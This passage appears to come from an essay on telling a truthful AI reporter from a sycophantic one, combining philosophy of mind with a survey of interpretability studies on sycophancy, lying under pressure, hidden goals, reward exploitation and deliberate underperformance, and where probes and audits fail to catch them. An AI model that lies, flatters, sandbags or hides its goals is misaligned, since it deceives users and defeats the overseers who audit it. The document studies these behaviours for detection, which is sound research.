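One reply is that no such machine could exist. Using a rough estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, Block calculated that an hour's conversation of 100 sentences would require:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations

That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also thought programmers could save space with a tree of replies and a restricted vocabulary such as Basic English, which has 850 words.

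Dennett thought that in our world, only an intelligent agent will ever pass such a conversational test. The mere logical possibility of a machine like Block's did not interest him. He compared the machine to a supposed magnet that attracts iron but lacks the internal alignment of ordinary magnets. If physicists found one, he argued, they would have more important questions to answer than whether to call it a magnet.

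This is a reasonable reply from someone who wants a theory of actual minds. But a reporter whose evaluator is never wrong is also far-fetched. Someone who dismisses Block's machine for this reason should probably dismiss our fully matched reporters too, and study reporters that agree only on tested inputs.

Another reply adds a minimal condition on a system's internal processing. Block reports that in 1978 Dennett proposed counting a system as intelligent only if it produces its sensible responses without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block replied that accepting any such condition means accepting psychologism, the view that intelligence depends on how behavior is produced internally. A version of Block's machine might also meet the condition if a system only has to postpone the explosion, while people might fail if they have to avoid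 it altogether.

The concession does little harm to interpretationism, which can include conditions on a system's internal workings. Dennett's condition excludes the stored table, but it doesn't help us choose between the two interpretations, because the truthful and sycophantic reporters can both meet it.

Dennett also questioned whether looking up an answer shows a lack of intelligence. A navigator who finds a ship's position from tables computed in advance shows foresight. If a reporter's stored answers show intelligence in this way, the reporter's aim might be that of the people who wrote the answers. Suppose honest programmers and flattering programmers write the same table because their evaluator is never wrong. The two machines would then have the same internal workings and the same behavior, so their aims could differ only because of their histories.

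### Does interpretationism find too many minds?

Block's machine is imaginary, but some critics think interpretationism already implies that some mindless real machines have minds. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that a coherent story about a system's behavior may misdescribe what produces it. We could say that a robot vacuum wants to clean an apartment, or that the chess computer Deep Blue is pondering its moves, when it may only be processing data about transitions between states. DeVita suggests that our habit of attributing mental states probably evolved for creatures with brains like ours and goes wrong when we talk to chatbots.

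An interpretationist can answer DeVita's charge in several ways. For Dennett, attributing beliefs to a system must let us make predictions that we couldn't feasibly make otherwise, and a simple vacuum may fail this test. *Deflating Deflationism* adds that knowledge, belief and desire can be understood in undemanding terms. Interpretationists also deny that belief requires a particular architecture, whereas DeVita's charge relies partly on the claim that chatbots lack the architecture behind the psychology of living things. The charge is stronger against a version of interpretationism based only on behavior, since that version would also imply that Block's machine has beliefs.

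DeVita would replace talk of belief and desire with diagrams called cognitive graphs. The counterpart of a belief links a query to stored information and then to possible answers, each with a degree of certainty. The counterpart of a desire also ranks the answers relative to a goal. A system asked what color the sky is might rank "blue" first and output it.

The problem of the two reporters remains even in these neutral terms. If the evaluator is never wrong, ranking answers by truth puts the same answer first as ranking them by acceptability. To complete the graph, we would still have to say which goal produced the ranking.

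### Interpreting what is inside

Lewis avoids the problem by rejecting premise 2 completely. Elliott reports that Lewis later called his 1974 paper "too behaviouristic". Lewis's later scheme applies to a whole kind of creature and interprets inner states instead of behaviour.

Suppose developers make 100 copies of a sycophantic reporter and train each to predict a different evaluator. In 99 copies, a certain internal state leads the reporter to repeat its evaluator's mistakes. The last copy's evaluator is never wrong, so the same state leads only to true answers. If these copies form a kind, Lewis can say that the state is a desire for acceptance in all 100. A truthful reporter with a different design could give all the same answers as the last copy and still have a different aim.

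Williams also interprets internal states, because of Block's machine. Pautz explains that if a theory assigned beliefs directly to a whole subject, based on its behavior, it would have to credit the machine with the beliefs of the person it imitates. On Williams's theory, a subject has a basic belief only if it is in a repeatable internal state to which the best interpretation assigns that belief.

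One of Pautz's two objections to Williams's theory concerns Connectionist Sally, who has conscious experiences and acts sensibly, but whose neural network doesn't divide into separate states for separate beliefs. Intuitively she has beliefs, but Williams's theory implies that she doesn't. A language model is also a neural network, so it may not divide this way either. The objection applies less to Lewis, because he often treated a subject's whole system of beliefs and desires as a single state and left open whether it divides further.

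In the other objection, Sally has an inner state that has always made her run from lions. One day a pebble triggers it, and she reaches for the pebble. Williams's theory seems to imply that for a moment she secretly believes a lion is there, which Pautz finds absurd. Someone who agrees with Pautz might also deny that the last of the 100 copies has a secret desire for approval, since nothing it says or would say puts approval ahead of truth. Lewis would have to reply that what a state does in the rest of its kind matters more than what it does in this one copy.

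### When there is no fact of the matter

An interpretationist can also keep premise 2 and accept that no fact determines which aim the reporters have. Quine argued for this kind of indeterminacy in translation. If speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, we could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", and adjust the rest of our translation so that either version fits everything they say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the indeterminacy of translation and interpretation implies that there can never be a single correct way of determining what people mean and believe. Lewis also accepted that if several interpretations tie for best, the truth is indeterminate between them.

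Davidson's comparison with temperature scales fits fully matched reporters better than reporters that agree only on tested questions. When reporters are fully matched, "it aims at truth" and "it aims at acceptance" lead us to expect the same answers from both. We could say that one aims at truth and the other at acceptance, just as we could give the temperature of one room in Celsius and that of an equally warm room in Fahrenheit.

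Even if we accept this, some facts about the reporters remain determinate. When the reporters give the same answers, a reporter can believe the diamond is gone on both interpretations, which differ only about why it says so. The reporters' workings also remain determinate. If one reporter's answer passes through a model of its evaluator and the other's doesn't, engineers can discover this difference whether or not it gives the reporters different aims.

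## What have experiments found inside models that give sycophantic answers?

Experiments on the processes inside language models that produce sycophantic answers bear on three claims about a model that agrees with a mistaken user: that it still encodes the correct answer, that it encodes the user's opinion separately, and that changing one of these encodings alters the answer without changing the other encoding. If all three were true, engineers might be able to tell which process produced a given answer.

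### Answers with and without pressure

Sometimes we can tell from a model's answers alone that it has the correct information but states something false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains about 1,500 scenarios that give a model an incentive to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of scenario in this benchmark, including requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

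The researchers also ask the model neutrally about the same fact three times. If these answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure counts as inaccurate but honest.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the method is now more interesting than the exact rates.

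Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition doesn't work for a thorough sycophant. If such a model expects its evaluator to think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will say "Sydney" in reply to neutral questions too, and their benchmark will count this as an honest mistake. Researchers have to study the model's internal activity to find out whether it registers the right answer.

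### Does the model register the error?

A model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia may have missed the mistake, or registered it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register the mistake. Pandey studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked the heads by how much each one's output changed when a user stated a wrong opinion instead of a right one, and separately by how much it changed when the model read a false statement instead of a true one, with no user's opinion involved.

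In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 heads appeared in the top 15 of both rankings, when chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with wrong opinions 81% of the time instead of 28%, while its accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to carry an error signal that helps the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, though the model can judge isolated statements equally well without it.

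Further training can reduce sycophancy without removing these heads' shared role. Llama-3.3-70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer posttraining. Its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, down from 39% in the older model, but its two top-72 lists still shared 51 heads, compared with 57 in the older model.

Pandey compared prompts containing wrong opinions with prompts containing right ones. The study did not compare cases where the model agreed with a wrong opinion to cases where it disagreed, and Gemma-2-2B disagreed with most of the wrong opinions. The study is therefore better evidence that models register users' errors in general than that they register the particular errors they go on to endorse. Silencing the heads also did not have the same effect in models with 70 billion parameters, probably because other parts of a large model can do the same job.

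Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B questions, then asked each one again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They paired each case where the model dropped its original answer for the user's with a case where the same user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one. Probes trained on such pairs distinguished the two kinds of case with an AUROC above 0.95, so the model's internal activity carries information about whether it is departing from its own answer.

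General truth probes mostly failed to detect this information, and posttraining may be part of the reason. Probes trained on several kinds of ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model but only 0.62 in the posttrained assistant.

Probes can also succeed by detecting a model's vocabulary. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared probes with simple classifiers given only the text. The probes did better by 15.2% in Llama-8B, but the text classifiers did better by 8.7% in Falcon-H1R. The Falcon-H1R probes therefore gave no evidence of anything that a careful reader couldn't find in the text.

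A model could register that "Sydney" is wrong without having "Canberra" ready as an answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to seven models, most with about seven billion parameters. When a user stated a wrong answer, the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then applied the logit lens, which estimates what answer a model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. Llama-3.1-8B began to favor the correct answer between layers 16 and 19 when the user gave no opinion, but did not strongly favor it at any layer when the user stated a wrong answer.

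This result suggests that the model may never retrieve the correct answer, rather than retrieving and then overriding it. But the logit lens detects an answer only once it is in a form the model could output, so the correct answer might be present in another form. Wang and colleagues also reduced sycophancy by replacing activations with those from the same question asked without an opinion. In Llama, they did this at the last of 32 layers, which is close to replacing the output itself, so the result tells us little about the earlier steps.

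### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, which covers three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, provides the clearest evidence that a model handles the user's opinion separately. In one example, the model correctly chooses (D), helium, when the user gives no opinion. The researchers then get it to answer "B" in two ways. In the first, the user says that the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model agrees because the user suggested it. In the second, the user gives no opinion, but the researchers swap the labels so that helium is now (B), and the model chooses it because it is correct.

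To find where the two processes differ, the researchers replaced the activations at one layer with those from the original question and measured how much this restored the original answer, "D".

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacements had almost no effect on the relabeled question before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer, but they began to affect the question with the user's opinion around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the position where the model will produce its answer several layers before the model retrieves that answer.

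In one of the three models, a small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Probes could read the answer the user favored from these heads' output much better than they could read the correct answer. When the researchers silenced the heads, most of the sycophancy disappeared, while accuracy on questions without an opinion fell only slightly. In the other two models, the opinion was spread across more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming it, so the heads don't just copy a letter or a word.

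When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without suggesting an answer, only four of the ten most important heads were the same. Several of the others strongly encoded the original, correct answer, and the researchers think these heads suppress it. This may not be direct evidence that the correct answer is still present, because the model had stated that answer earlier in the conversation and the heads may encode only that statement.

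A truthful reporter may treat a user's opinion as evidence, so a separate route for opinions inside a model doesn't show that the model is a sycophant. *BASIL* (2025) makes this point and, as a control, compares the effect of the user's opinion with the effect of an unnamed third party's.

Wang and colleagues' results are hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence. A system that weighed opinions as evidence should give a professor's opinion more weight than a beginner's, but the user's claimed expertise didn't change any model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4%. Changing "they believe" to "I believe" had a larger effect, raising agreement by 13.6% on average, although an expert's opinion is equally good evidence in either form.

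### Changing the answer from inside

If a model encodes the user's opinion separately from its estimate of the truth, engineers may be able to change one without the other. A common method is steering, in which researchers shift the model's activations along a direction to strengthen or weaken a behavior. They find the direction by subtracting one average activation from another, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth.

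Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used steering to separate three behaviors: genuine agreement, in which a model agrees with a user's true claim; sycophantic agreement, in which it agrees with a false claim although it answers correctly when asked neutrally; and sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B (cosine about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). In the middle layers, the two kinds could be distinguished using these directions with an AUROC above 0.97.

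Steering the model along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often it agreed sycophantically by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the other behaviors by only about one point. Praise had a separate direction throughout the model, so training a chatbot to flatter people less might not stop it from endorsing their mistakes. The effects were weaker on harder questions about common misconceptions.

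Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found steering less precise after presenting each topic to Llama-3-8B from both sides. The model tended to agree both with users who preferred cats to dogs and with users who preferred dogs to cats. Steering against agreement reduced this two-sided agreement by 89%, but also reduced agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The steering affected both kinds of agreement even though the model represented them differently.

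Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering may have been more selective because they calculated a separate direction for each kind of agreement, whereas Buchan calculated one from agreement and disagreement in general. Even so, Buchan's result shows that researchers can sometimes tell two behaviors apart in a model's activations without being able to change just one of them.

Other results vary from model to model. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied models that gave up correct answers when a user expressed doubt. One of their probes detected this in Gemma-3-4B with 99.6% accuracy, but steering with such probes often made the model's output worse. Steering a few attention heads was more effective. With it, Llama-3.2-3B gave up 25.0% of its correct answers, down from 51.7%, but Gemma still gave up 34.4%, down from 40.7%.

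Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model gives in on a matter of fact, then tested them on matters of opinion. The probes scored 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that neither of the two small models it tested had a linear direction for capitulation that was useful for steering.

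The best-supported claim is that models encode the user's stated opinion separately. The main evidence is a comparison that holds the model's answer fixed, which researchers backed up with interventions and by phrasing the opinion in several ways. This evidence covers only small models and opinions that the user states in the conversation. There is also good evidence, some from larger models, that models detect a user's error, but it is less clear that they keep the correct answer available.

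The evidence is weakest for the claim that engineers can change one encoding and leave the other intact. Steering results are mixed, and researchers usually check only that the model remains accurate in general after an intervention. That doesn't show that its estimate of the truth on the specific question has stayed the same.

### Agreement with a user who is right

These studies use models whose answers change with the user's stated opinion, and researchers rely on that change to decide which answers are sycophantic. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) makes the change part of its definition, so agreement isn't sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer without hearing the user's belief. By this definition, a sycophantic reporter that already knows what its evaluator thinks doesn't count as sycophantic, because it gives the same answer whether or not the evaluator states an opinion.

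Vennemeyer and colleagues classify agreement by whether the user's claim is true. Under this scheme, a sycophantic model that says Australia's capital is Canberra only because the user said so counts as genuinely agreeing. The direction that separates genuine from sycophantic agreement may therefore indicate whether the model is saying something false, rather than why it is agreeing. If so, it would give the same reading for a truthful and a sycophantic reporter whenever the evaluator is right.

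The researchers also used questions whose answers people can check, such as which element is helium. But developers most need to identify a sycophantic reporter when they can't check its answers, as with the diamond in the SmartVault. More tests of the same kind won't help, because results that both hypotheses predict equally well can't favor either. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states this point formally.

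The relabeled helium question comes closest to the problem of the two reporters, because one model gives the same answer for two different reasons. But anyone who reads the prompts can tell the two versions apart, since only one contains the user's opinion. The two reporters would give the same answers to identical prompts.

### A closer experiment

A closer test would train two copies of a model to give matching answers for different reasons. Suppose one evaluator, Ann, is wrong about Australian geography, and another, Bob, is wrong about chemistry. Each training question names the evaluator who will mark it. Developers train one copy to give the true answer whoever is marking, and the other to give the answer the named evaluator believes. Asked for the capital of Australia, the second copy learns to say "Sydney" to Ann and "Canberra" to Bob. If Ann were the only evaluator, this copy might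 come to believe that Sydney is the capital, and it would then be mistaken rather than sycophantic.

To confirm that the copies differ, the developers ask them new questions that Ann or Bob gets wrong. They then give both copies, unlabeled, to an independent team, along with a set of questions that the named evaluator gets right and that both copies answer the same way. The team must decide which copy is truthful. It may train probes and intervene on activations, but it may not ask any other questions.

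A team that guessed would be right half the time with a single pair, but would get 15 or more of 20 separately trained pairs right only about 2% of the time. A second team should try the same task with only the copies' answers. If it does better than chance, the answers must differ in some incidental way, such as length. The developers should also include some pairs in which both copies are truthful but learned from different questions, to check that the first team isn't just detecting a difference in training data.

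Interventions would be the most informative part of the test. As in the earlier test for aims, the team could separately change a copy's estimate of the truth and its estimate of Ann's opinion to see which one determines its answer. The team would first have to find both estimates using questions on which the two estimates always agree. It could practice on other pairs whose identities it knows, provided the methods also work on new pairs.

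This experiment would test reporters that agree only on a limited set of questions. If two reporters agreed on every possible input, the developers could not confirm that they differ by asking them questions. The developers could try to create such a pair by training the sycophantic copy further with evaluators who are never wrong. But that training might turn the copy into a truthful reporter, and the developers could not find out whether it had by questioning it.

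### Models with hidden goals and rules

Several studies have tried parts of this experiment using model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an unusual or unwanted trait. *AuditBench* (2026) describes auditing games, in which teams try to identify a trait that researchers have planted in a model. In one game, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded. In another, the models' answers alone were not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

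Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each question gives ten facts, such as whether logging is on and how risky a request is, but the rule uses only one to four of them. Some copies explain their decisions correctly, some confidently cite facts that the rule doesn't use, and some have no training in explaining their decisions.

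An AI auditor sees ten of a copy's decisions and has to predict the rest. Several rules may fit those ten, so the auditor is in a similar position to a developer whose tests fit both a truthful and a sycophantic reporter.

When the model's explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were missing or false, methods that estimate how much each fact affects the decision improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows a calculation through the network, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that many of the less successful methods mainly detected which facts the model represented, not which ones it used. It would also be hard to tell the two reporters apart with such methods, since both might represent the evaluator's opinion while only one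 uses it to choose an answer.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) comes closer to comparing matching answers. The researchers took eight models with hidden goals and compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. They removed the model's written reasoning, asked it "Did you respond truthfully?" and applied four kinds of probe to its activations. The probes' median AUROCs were between 0.89 and 0.91, no better than the 0.91 for the models' own reports. All four probes did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, scoring between 0.60 and 0.64.

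Even a perfect lie detector would miss a sycophantic reporter whose evaluator is right, because that reporter's answers are true. The team would have to identify the reporter's motive, and interventions don't always separate one motive from another. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that steered OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20b using features related to sycophancy and features related to scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals. Both sets of features increased the model's awareness of being tested by a similar amount. A researcher who tried only the sycophancy features could have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to sycophancy.

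A closer experiment's result could also depend on how developers train the two copies. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), from LASR Labs, compares 61 small models trained with seven techniques, plus 96 variants trained to imitate other models. Internal methods were often worse at finding a trait when developers mixed it into normal posttraining than when they added it afterward. A method that identified the copies trained with Ann and Bob might therefore fail on a chatbot that became sycophantic through ordinary human ratings. To guard against this, developers could train some of the pairs on such ratings, using raters whose mistakes they know.
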